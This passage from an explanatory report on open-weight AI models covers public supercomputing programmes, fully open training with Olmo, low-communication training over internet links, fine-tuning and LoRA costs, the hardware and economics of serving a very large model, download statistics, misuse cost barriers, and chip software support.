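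Europe's public programme centres on the supercomputers of EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries buy them. Hubs called "AI factories" draw on these machines. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s. It is in the top ten of the world supercomputer ranking, and a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque, should follow in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia accelerators at its Memphis site in 2025, eight times as many as JUPITER and nearly nineteen times as many as Alps. The ranking overstates how well public machines compare with private ones, because it measures the high-precision arithmetic used in simulations and most AI companies don't enter their clusters.

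The EU wants to close this gap with "gigafactories", each of which would have about 100,000 advanced chips, as the European Commission has suggested. In July 2026, it invited bids for up to seven. It hopes for more than €10 billion of public money, including contributions from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. But only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened, and the chips would still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). The tender also asks for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" (quoted in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, 2026, by the think tank Open Future), so universities may have to compete with paying customers for the chips.

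### OLMo and fully open training

Ai2, the Seattle non-profit behind the OLMo models, has about 200 staff and trains on its own clusters. Its Olmo 3 models, released in late 2025, have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of training the larger model, which took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training and two shorter stages, one on selected texts and one on longer texts, took 47 days, including time lost to crashes. Post-training took nine days, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. That was 16% of the total, compared with 0.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures exclude the research beforehand and the further training that produced an improved version, Olmo 3.1.

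Ettinger and colleagues compared that version with other models on tests that Ai2 chose. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on competition mathematics (MATH and the harder AIME 2025), programming (LiveCodeBench), advanced science questions (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU).

| Model | Data published | MATH | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus Instruct 70B | Yes | 36.2 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 27.9 | 70.2 |
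| OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | Yes | 49.2 | 0.9 | 10.6 | 36.4 | 77.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Yes | 96.2 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 57.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | No | 80.2 | 13.4 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | No | 92.6 | 56.3 | 79.5 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | No | 95.4 | 70.9 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 88.8 |

Olmo 3.1 was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. It beats Qwen 3 at competition mathematics but trails it in programming, science and general knowledge. Its lead over Apertus is more surprising, because pre-training Apertus took about six times as much computation. The main difference is probably that Ai2 trained Olmo 3.1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list that method as future work for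 Apertus. For tasks like these, a public project's post-training can matter more than the size of its supercomputer.

Ai2 also publishes nearly everything it uses in training. For Olmo 3, this includes 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text, the exact mixture for each stage, the code and the checkpoints. Ai2 provides a 150-billion-token sample for people with fewer chips. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the sample would take about 6,000 H100-hours at the speed Ai2 achieved and cost roughly $12,000, which a university group might be able to afford.

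Researchers can use the data to check whether a result is genuine. Some found that reinforcement learning improved a model's mathematics scores about as much when the rewards had nothing to do with correct answers as when they depended on them. Ettinger and colleagues note that this can happen when the test questions were already in the training text, because the model may have half-memorised the answers and almost any further training can bring them out. To rule this out, Ai2 published a set of Olmo 3 models for such experiments, after removing reinforcement-learning examples that overlapped with the earlier training text. Researchers can also trace a chain of reasoning from Olmo 3 back to the documents it may have come from.

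Checkpoints also help researchers study when a model acquires an ability. In November 2026, Ai2 released 1,707 of them with Olmicro, a set of five small models trained with the same recipe. The smallest, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day to pre-train on one eight-chip server, and the largest, with 2.7 billion, takes about a week on sixteen such servers, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average score to within 0.3 points. A laboratory with one server can therefore test a training method on the small models and roughly predict how it will work on a somewhat larger one. The trend may not hold for models a hundred times larger.

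Ai2's funding is less secure than its output suggests. Its largest project, to build open models for science, has $152 million over five years ($75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia). This has already paid for a new cluster, but it is only about $30 million a year. When Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026, board chair Bill Hilf told the news site GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Farhadi and several colleagues, including a co-leader of OLMo, then joined Microsoft. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that Ai2's main funder was replacing its annual grant with money for individual proposals and would probably favour applications over new foundation models. The funder said its strategy was still under development.

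### Training over ordinary internet links

Organisations that each have a few servers could in principle combine them. The obstacle is the network. In ordinary data parallelism, the copies of the model exchange their proposed adjustments after every step, which is practical inside a data centre but hopeless over most internet connections. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way round this in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for Distributed Low-Communication training. It works as follows:

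1. Every worker, which can be a single server or a whole cluster, starts with the same weights.
2. Each worker trains its own copy for H ordinary steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. H is typically several hundred.
3. Each worker calculates how far every weight has moved since the start of the round.
4. The workers share these changes and average them.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the shared weights. It carries over part of the movement from previous rounds, so a weight that keeps moving in one direction moves further.
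6. All workers take the new shared weights and begin the next round.

Over N steps, the workers communicate N/H times rather than N. If H is 1 and both optimisers are the simplest kind, the method is the same as ordinary data parallelism. With only one round, it amounts to training several models separately and averaging them at the end. DiLoCo resembles federated learning, an older technique for training on data that stays on people's own devices. One difference is that between rounds, DiLoCo's workers keep the running averages that smooth their adjustments, as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains.

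Sharing changes less often greatly reduces the time chips spend idle. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the changes take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 160 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. Suppose each worker has eight H100s and processes a million tokens per step, which takes about 22 seconds. If the workers shared changes after every step, their chips would be idle for 88% of the time. If they shared every 500 steps, sending would add an average of about 0.3 seconds per step, or under 2% of the time. Receiving the average also takes time, but this hardly alters the comparison. Experiments with models of up to 10 billion parameters have reduced communication by a factor of up to 500, according to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025).

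In DiLoCo, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average becomes less useful if H is too large. DiLoCo also doesn't reduce the memory each worker needs, because every worker must hold the entire model. At the 13 bytes per weight that SK Telecom used, a model with 72 billion parameters needs over 900 gigabytes before counting intermediate results. That takes six B200s, so someone with a gaming computer can't take part.

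In 2024, the American start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. The company chose the participants itself. Nous Research, another American company, also chose the participants for Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that was still in training in early 2026.

The largest finished run of this kind is probably the one described in *Covenant-72B* (2026), which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens and was open to anyone with suitable hardware. *Covenant-72B* reports scores competitive with those of two similarly sized models trained on ordinary clusters, K2 from the research group LLM360 and Meta's LLaMA. It notes that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in data, methods and number of tokens. The two comparison models are also old, so the result is better evidence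 that the training method works than that the model is useful today.

Pluralis, a company that divides the model itself among participants, completed another public run in June 2026. Its 8-billion-parameter model processed 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, according to *Agora* (2026). That is an average of 9 quadrillion useful operations per second, about what 26 of DeepSeek's H800s delivered when training V3. Ai2 used nearly three times as much computation to train the largest Olmicro model, and finished in a week on 128 newer chips. Pooling removes the need to own a cluster, but so far it has supplied far less computing capacity than a cluster does.

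### Starting from someone else's weights

Continued pre-training means resuming the first stage of training from a finished model's weights, usually with new text. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, is one example. Its developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens, according to the Swiss web agency Liip, and the new version also accepts images and audio. At the speed of the original training run, 2 trillion tokens would take about 800,000 GPU-hours, or $1.6 million, compared with 6 million GPU-hours and $12 million for the first 15 trillion. The Swiss team was building on its own model, but the licence lets anyone do so, and the computation would cost an outsider the same.

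Post-training alone is cheaper still. Repeating Olmo 3's nine days of post-training on 1,024 chips would cost about $440,000. Distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another, may be the cheapest method. In early 2025, DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, each pass through the data would take only 8 billion tokens, while pre-training takes trillions. The resulting model scored 56% on AIME 2025, compared with 13% for Alibaba's own Qwen 2.5, but it did worse on a test of instruction following and much worse on one of general chat. DeepSeek also needed R1 to generate the examples, and training R1 had cost far more.

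Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, by post-training a base model from Zhipu AI. It used 512 chips in an ordinary cluster rather than scattered machines. EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the starting points for MeditronFO, a framework for medical models.

The drawback is that the company depends on the model's original developer. A company that starts from Qwen inherits whatever Alibaba put into the training text and usually can't find out what that was. It also needs Alibaba or somebody else to keep releasing better base models, because it can't produce them itself.

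### How far these models are from the frontier

Training computation is a rough measure of how much each route has achieved in training models from scratch. Most of the totals below come from the rule of six. Llama 3.1, a company's model from 2024, is included for comparison.

| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Internet, open to anyone | 8 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² |
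| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet, chosen participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Non-profit's cluster | 32 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | National supercomputer | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Company's cluster | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

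On the trend from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, the largest training runs passed Apertus's total compute around the start of 2023, more than two years before its release. They passed Covenant-72B's total in late 2020, more than five years before that model's release. The two models' abilities lag by less, because newer data and methods get more out of each FLOP.

Even so, the best of these models compete with mid-sized open-weight models, not the strongest ones. Olmo 3.1 roughly matched Qwen 3 32B, which was never Alibaba's largest model and was more than six months old by then. Ibrahim found that weaknesses on key tasks still limited Apertus's competitiveness a year after its launch. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models" and that the aim is a trustworthy model that organisations can inspect and build on. Liip added Apertus 1.5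 to the open-source version of its chatbot for the city of Zurich within a day of the model's release, but the main service runs on a closed OpenAI model.

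## What it takes to run and adapt a downloaded model

Kimi K3's weights are free to download, but they take up 1.56 terabytes, and running them requires a server that rents for hundreds of dollars a day. A small model runs on a laptop its user already owns. Most of the difference comes from how much memory each model takes up and how many bytes the hardware must read to produce each token.

### How much memory a model needs

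A simple rule gives the memory:

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + cache per token × tokens in use

The cache holds attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the software doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. "Tokens in use" covers all the conversations running at once, so the cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

A model with 8 billion parameters takes 4 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, which leaves room for other programs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, also caches 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, which comes to 131 kilobytes per token at 2 bytes per number. A conversation of 10,000 tokens adds 1.3 gigabytes, and one of 128,000 tokens, the longest the model accepts, adds 17 gigabytes, about four times as much as the weights.

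At half a byte per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes. The download is somewhat larger because it mixes 4-bit and 16-bit weights, according to a user's notes on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes together, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. Eight B200s have only about 1.4 terabytes, less than the weights alone, so K3 needs sixteen of them. Nvidia's recipe for running K3 on H200s, which are older still, uses 32.

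K3's cache is small for such a large model. Only 24 of its 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, and they need about 27 kilobytes per token, a fifth of what Llama 3.1 8B uses. The other 69 layers keep a running summary of fixed size. These figures come from LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), which describes how the group adapted SGLang, its rival to vLLM, to the model. However, when eight chips share K3 in the usual way, each must hold a full copy of the growing cache. A conversation of a million tokens, the most K3 can handle, therefore takes about 28 gigabytes on every chip. The weights leave at most 93 gigabytes free on each B300, enough for three such conversations. LMSYS instead has each chip store the cache for only every eighth token, which makes room for nearly eight times as much text.

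Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators with fast links between them, and says that larger groups of closely connected chips make inference more efficient. Memory may be part of the reason. After loading the weights, eight B300s have about 740 gigabytes left for conversations, while 64 have nearly 17,000, or about 23 times as much.

### How fast it can answer

Because the hardware has to read every active weight for each token, memory bandwidth limits the speed for a single user:

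tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A typical laptop reads about 100 gigabytes per second, so a 4-gigabyte model can't produce more than 25 tokens per second on it. The laptop also has to read the cache, so the limit drops to about 19 once the conversation reaches 10,000 tokens. Both speeds are faster than most people read.

K3 has 104 billion active parameters, but it stores only its experts at 4 bits. Its attention weights take up about 72 gigabytes, according to LMSYS, and the model uses all of them for every token. That corresponds to 36 billion weights at 16 bits. The other 68 billion active weights take at least half a byte each, or 34 gigabytes in total, so each token requires reading at least 106 gigabytes. A B300, like a B200, reads about 8 terabytes per second.

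| | 8-billion-parameter model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 4 GB | 1,560 GB |
| Hardware | One laptop | 16 B300-class chips |
| Combined memory bandwidth | 0.1 TB per second | 128 TB per second |
| Read for each token | 4 GB | At least 106 GB |
| Highest possible speed for one user | 25 tokens per second | About 1,200 tokens per second |

vLLM's developers measured 118 tokens per second on sixteen GB300s, which combine the same accelerator with an ordinary processor. That is a tenth of the limit. Each token took 8.5 milliseconds, but reading the weights should have taken only about 0.8. On eight chips, with half the bandwidth, K3 still produced 111 tokens per second, so bandwidth can't have been what held it back.

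Most of the remaining time goes on coordination. Each chip holds a slice of the model's tables and calculates a partial result, and the chips have to combine these results before any of them can continue. In the simplest arrangement they do this twice per layer, or 186 times per token. The messages are tiny with only one user, but every exchange has a minimum delay. Each chip also runs hundreds of small programs per token, and each takes time to start.

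LMSYS's engineers documented how much these delays matter. Their first working version produced 44 tokens per second, and after fifteen rounds of improvements it reached 113 with the same weights. Early work on running fewer programs and copying less data saved about 7 milliseconds per token, and later work on faster communication saved about 3.4. The engineers describe the communication work as the largest gain because it added 28 tokens per second. It looks bigger by that measure because each token was already taking less time.

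*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026) simulated K3 and three other models on 32 chips and also found that communication took up most of the time, 90–96%. Splitting each table across sixteen chips took about four times as long as splitting it across two and spreading the experts more widely. But the simulation covered reading a 4,096-token prompt rather than writing an answer, and it modelled ordinary server connections, which are slower than the links in vLLM's test. Its percentages therefore don't apply directly to the 118 tokens per second.

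### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding makes better use of the time spent on each pass through the model:

1. A small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens. vLLM's set-up uses seven.
2. The large model processes all the guesses in one pass and calculates which token it would have chosen at each position.
3. The software keeps the guesses up to the first one that the large model rejects, and replaces that one with the large model's own choice.
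4. The draft model starts again from there.

The large model checks every token, so speculation doesn't lower the quality of the answers. It raised K3's speed on sixteen chips from 118 to 370 tokens per second. The gain is larger when the text is more predictable. In the vLLM tests, each pass yielded about 4.7 tokens for coding and similar tasks but 2.6 for creative writing. The published commands for reproducing the fast results on eight chips use a set of predictable prompts, so 370 is probably near the highest speed a user would see. The company OpenZeka (2026) tested K3 on a single server with eight B300s and measured 188 tokens per second with speculation and 101 without.

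OpenZeka also found that speculation becomes a bottleneck when many people use the server at once. With one user, the chips have spare arithmetic capacity, so checking extra tokens adds almost no time, but on a busy server those checks compete with other users' requests. LMSYS reports that in ordinary chat, the large model typically rejects five of every eight positions it checks. LMSYS's software therefore estimates which guesses the large model will probably accept and drops the rest before the check. With 256 simultaneous chat requests, this raised total output by 68%.

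### Running large models on small machines

People without a server full of accelerators can keep the experts in cheaper ordinary memory and only the rest of the model on a GPU, but the model then runs more slowly. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution*, measured a server's CPU reading expert weights at about 300 gigabytes per second, under 4% of the bandwidth of one B300. If K3's attention weights were on GPUs and the CPU had to read the other 34 gigabytes for each token, the limit would be about nine tokens per second. The machine would also need about 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory.

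The alternative is to copy experts to the GPU as the router selects them. On an older workstation GPU, copying a single expert of DeepSeek-R1 took 1.11 milliseconds, and the model uses eight in each layer. Copying is worthwhile only if many tokens need the same expert. Xu and colleagues wrote a scheduler that decides at each layer which experts to copy and which to leave to the processor. It processed large batches 1.2 to 4.4 times as fast as the best existing program, depending on the model, the machine and the workload. This is more useful for jobs that can run overnight than for a person waiting for an answer.

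Models between these extremes can run on desktop computers. *MiMo-V2.5 + DFlash speculative decoding on a 2× DGX Spark pair*, a user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes running a 310-billion-parameter model on two of Nvidia's small desktop computers. The model produced 22 tokens per second without speculative decoding and 28 to 67 with it, depending on the type of text.

### Why a busy host is cheaper

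A server that produces 111 tokens per second for one user on eight chips produces about 14 per chip. The busiest set-up in the vLLM tests handled more than 2,000 per chip each second, although that count may include input as well as output tokens. The hardware costs the same per hour in both cases.

The gain comes from batching, in which each reading of the weights serves many users. A mixture-of-experts model needs a large batch to get the full benefit. K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts in each layer, so each expert has a 1 in 56 chance of receiving a given token. If the router spreads tokens evenly, ten users' tokens will go to about 16% of the experts, with hardly any overlap. With 256 users, nearly all the experts are in use, and the hardware reads almost the entire 1,560 gigabytes at each step. That is 6 gigabytes per token, compared with at least 106 for a single user. With 1,000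 users, it falls to about 1.6 gigabytes.

Larger batches also slow the response to each user, because each step takes longer. *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, measured this trade-off on a coding workload in which the model acts as an agent. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* gives the same measurements for an older type of chip. The costs below are per million total tokens, including those the model reads, and assume that the operator rents the chips at a large cloud company's price of $2.26 per hour for a B300 and $1.86 for a GB200.

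| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | B300: tokens per second per chip | B300: cost per million | GB200: tokens per second per chip | GB200: cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,855 | $0.08 | 6,234 | $0.083 |
| 50 | 6,083 | $0.10 | 4,579 | $0.11 |
| 100 | 4,051 | $0.15 | 2,273 | $0.23 |
| 150 | 2,075 | $0.30 | 1,247 | $0.41 |
| 200 | 2,027 | $0.31 | – | – |

Moonshot AI charges $15 per million tokens that K3 writes and $3 per million that it reads. If its servers still have the cache for a passage from an earlier request, reading that passage costs $0.30 per million. Even this price is three times the $0.10 that a million tokens cost at 50 tokens per second. A host also pays for chips that stand idle at night, for staff and, in Moonshot's case, for developing the model, so the difference isn't all profit.

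### When a private server pays for itself

A customer can compare the daily cost of a server with what the same work would cost through the API:

break-even number of users = daily cost of the server ÷ daily API bill per user

Suppose a programmer's coding agent writes a million tokens a day and reads 20 million, because it rereads the project at every step. Moonshot says more than 90% of input in coding comes from the cache. At 90%, the programmer's daily bill is $15 for output, $6 for 2 million new input tokens and $5.40 for 18 million cached ones, or $26.40 in total.

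Renting eight B300s at SemiAnalysis' retail price of $3 per chip-hour costs $576 a day. That is 22 times what a lone programmer would pay through the API, so a company would need 22 such programmers to break even. Hiring an engineer for $200,000 a year to look after the server would raise the break-even number to 43. With the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends, the company would need 175 programmers, even without the engineer.

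Beyond that point, a private server can be much cheaper. If the programmers' work resembles that in SemiAnalysis' test, eight B300s could serve about 80 of them in a ten-hour day, at around $7 each. This is optimistic, since a single server has no spare and people don't spread their requests evenly over the day. But an organisation with steady, heavy use can get much the same economies as a hosting company. The break-even number also depends on the API price, and would double if a host charged half as much as Moonshot.

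For most users of the largest open models, it makes sense to buy access from a host. They give up some of the privacy and permanence of having their own copy, but they can still change hosts without changing models, which customers of closed models often can't do. A small model can run on a laptop the user already owns, so the only extra expense is electricity.

### The cost of adapting a model

Full fine-tuning needs about as much memory per parameter as pre-training. SK Telecom used 13 bytes per parameter for A.X K2, but 16 is more common. At 16 bytes, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 gigabytes, which fits on one B200 but on almost no laptops. K3 would need 45 terabytes, or at least 156 B300s. The intermediate results of training would take up additional memory.

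Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this expense. The software leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted table is

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here A is a table with r rows, B is a table with r columns, and α is a fixed number that sets the strength of the change. Multiplying B by A gives a table the same size as W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million numbers. With r set to 16, A and B together have 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Only A and B need the full 16 bytes per parameter, while W can stay at 4 bits. An 8-billion-parameter model with 40 million adapter parameters would take less than 5 gigabytes of memory, plus space for intermediate results, so a gaming computer can often train it. The method also saves about a third of the arithmetic, because the software doesn't calculate adjustments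 for the original weights.

*An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested where to put the adapters in three open-weight models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. The models were trained to solve mathematics problems and to classify what users wanted. Adapting only the experts gave an average score of 69%, compared with 62% for adapting only the attention layers. The models also lost less of their existing knowledge when only the experts were adapted, with scores on a general knowledge test falling by 3 points rather than 10. Even r = 1 worked about as well as larger values, provided each expert had its own adapter.

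An adapter that takes little compute to train can still make a model worse at other tasks. One method that Li and colleagues tried lowered a model's score for following instructions by 16 points when they trained it on classification. A redesigned version with 40 million trainable parameters avoided this drop, though its scores on the two tasks were about 3 points lower. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the values held in memory to train those 40 million parameters take up 0.6 gigabytes, compared with 480 gigabytes for full fine-tuning.

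Anyone who adapts K3 with LoRA still needs enough chips to hold the model's 1.56 terabytes of weights. LMSYS applied LoRA to K3 with reinforcement learning, and in twelve hours the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 43% to 77%. The starting score is low for such a strong model, perhaps because the test limited how long K3 could reason. The run is therefore better evidence that the method works on a model this size than that K3 learned much mathematics. If the run used 64 chips at $3 an hour each, it would have cost about $2,300. The same methods can also remove a model's safeguards.

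### Which sizes people download

Most downloads are of models far smaller than any discussed so far. Among models whose publishers state the number of parameters, those with fewer than a billion account for 83% of all-time downloads from Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026). Rai (2026) confirms in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that these percentages come from Hugging Face's own analysis of its site, published on 14 August 2026. In an earlier analysis of the 50 most downloaded publishers, on Hugging Face's blog, models with fewer than a billion parameters made up 92% of downloads, and those with fewer than 100 million made up 40%.

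Many of these small models do jobs other than chat. The best known, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts sentences into lists of numbers so that a search program can find passages with similar meanings. It has about 22 million parameters and was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026. That count probably far exceeds the number of times people deliberately chose the model, because automated systems often fetch a model again whenever they start up, and each fetch counts as a download.

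This makes downloads a poor measure of how many people use a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, also counted each user only once. AI World points out that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 rank high on that measure. Sources also report different download totals. Alibaba told Rai that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while theCUBE Research gives about 2 billion over seven months.

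Download counts also leave out almost all hosted use. A hosting company can download K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) repeats Hugging Face's caution that its figures don't cover API use or private deployments. The largest models' 1% share of downloads is therefore good evidence that few people run them on their own machines, but it gives little idea of how much they are used overall.

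The figures also show how much effort goes into making models smaller. By August, Hugging Face had 28,531 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, usually with quantised weights. The Qwen team had published only 54 of them, and volunteers and other companies had made the rest.

### Does the cost keep misusers out?

In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the cost of running the largest models limits who can misuse them. He wrote it after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, and some people had called for restrictions on open models. Lambert estimates that if a developer released the weights of a similar model with 8 trillion parameters, running it would take around 100 H100s and cost about $10,000 a day, and it might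 still be slow. Far fewer people could run the model than download it. He argues that the release would give the best attackers better tools, but wouldn't give every teenager with an internet connection a devastating weapon.

Lambert presents these numbers as rough guesses, and his cost estimate already looks too high. At 4 bits per weight, 8 trillion parameters take up a little over 4 terabytes, which sixteen B300s could just hold. At $3 per chip-hour, sixteen chips cost $1,152 a day. K3, an existing model, needs half as many chips.

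A misuser can also rent the chips by the hour instead of buying them. Eight B300s cost $24 an hour, and in that time a single user with speculative decoding can get more than a million tokens of output. Someone running many attempts in parallel would also benefit from batching, as a hosting company does. Setup need not take up much of the rental time. One day after Moonshot released K3's weights, the cloud company Hyperstack (2026) had the model answering questions on its machines eleven minutes after starting the software. That doesn't include the time to book the machines, and Hyperstack has an interest in making the process look easy.

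Buying tokens from a host is cheaper still, but the host can record requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. A company that only rents out chips usually can't see what its customers ask a model to do, though it does have their payment details. Setting up a model across eight or more chips also takes some skill. The cost and skill required probably keep out people with little money or technical knowledge, and running a very large model continuously is expensive. But the cost is a weak barrier to a criminal group that can spend a few hundred dollars.

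The barrier also gets lower as models shrink. Users can compress a model, and developers can train small models to do some of what once required large ones, as DeepSeek did when it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers. The weights of a model that size take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Compression can reduce quality somewhat, and a model this small can't do everything that K3 can. Lambert's argument is therefore strongest for the largest models when they first come out, and weakens as smaller models acquire the same abilities.

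## Chip software, and why companies give models away

A weights file contains only numbers. Before a chip can use them, someone has to write software that implements the model's design on that kind of chip, and making a new design run fast can take experts weeks. Most of this software works best on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also spends heavily on open models, largely because they help it sell those chips.

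### From a weights file to a chip

Four layers of software connect the weights to the chip:

| Layer | What it does | Examples | On another company's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | Lists the operations in each of the model's layers | The code for DeepSeek-V4 in vLLM | Mostly the same |
| Serving engine | Queues requests, groups them into batches and manages the cache | vLLM, SGLang | Mostly the same |
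| Kernels | Carry out single operations, such as attention, on the chip | AMD's AITER library | Need rewriting, or at least tuning |
| Vendor's platform | Compiles and starts kernels, and moves data between chips | CUDA, ROCm, CANN | Different for each vendor |

When a user sends a prompt, the engine turns it into tokens, reserves memory for its cache and adds it to a batch. The model code then calls one kernel after another. The platform's compiler has translated each kernel into the chip's instructions, and the platform's driver starts the kernels on the chip.

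Nvidia launched its platform, CUDA, in 2007, and most AI software has developed around it. AMD's counterpart is ROCm and Huawei's is CANN. Google's TPUs use a compiler called XLA, which generates much of the chip-level program from model code written in the frameworks JAX or PyTorch. Engineers still write the most demanding kernels by hand.

A programmer can write a kernel in CUDA's own language, which gives close control over an Nvidia chip, or in a portable language such as Triton, which works on both Nvidia and AMD chips. For Kimi K3, vLLM's developers wrote specialised CUDA kernels for Nvidia's recent chips and slower Triton versions for everything else.

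New designs need the most work. According to *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now*, the hosting company Baseten's account of the launch, engineers had to write model code and kernels for K3's new kind of attention and adapt the engine to its prompt format and tool calls. Moonshot AI, Nvidia, AMD and the engine developers did much of this work between K3's launch and the release of its weights.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro on three companies' chips

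DeepSeek released V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, in late April 2026. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tracked its speed on different chips for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. On Nvidia's chips, vLLM and SGLang ran the model well from the first day.

Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, did not run V4-Pro correctly at first. One of its kernels was written for models that represent each token with 4,096 numbers, but V4-Pro uses 7,168. A safety check stopped the program with an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without changing the kernel, so for more than a week the engine ran V4-Pro without an error message but produced garbage. SemiAnalysis eventually supplied the fix.

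AMD's MI355X also ran V4-Pro on the first day, but at only one or two tokens per second for each user, which is slower than people read. The engine couldn't use the model's 4-bit expert weights on this chip, so it ran a slower 8-bit version. Where AMD had no working kernel, the engine fell back on PyTorch's general-purpose routines. AMD's engineers replaced these over the following month:

1. They got the 4-bit experts working and moved attention to kernels written in TileLang, another portable language.
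2. They added AITER kernels for an unusual step that V4 uses to pass results from layer to layer. The MI355X then overtook Nvidia's older H200 at some settings.
3. They rewrote attention again, this time in Triton, added a faster kernel for the experts and merged many small operations.

By 27 May, the MI355X was producing more than a hundred times as many tokens per second as on the first day, mostly because the first version was so slow. Between the release and early June, better software also raised the output of Nvidia's B200s from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. AMD's version of vLLM still lagged far behind Nvidia's.

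Huawei announced support for V4 on its newest Ascend chips within hours of the release, as Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Three other Chinese chip makers, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, did so the same day, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). These announcements may not mean much, since AMD could have made one for a version that was too slow to use. But Huawei had a head start, because DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend chips in mind. Huawei's chips also have a variant of TileLang, described in AscendNPU IR's *TileLang Integration*, so engineers can write kernels for them in a language much like the one AMD's engineers used.

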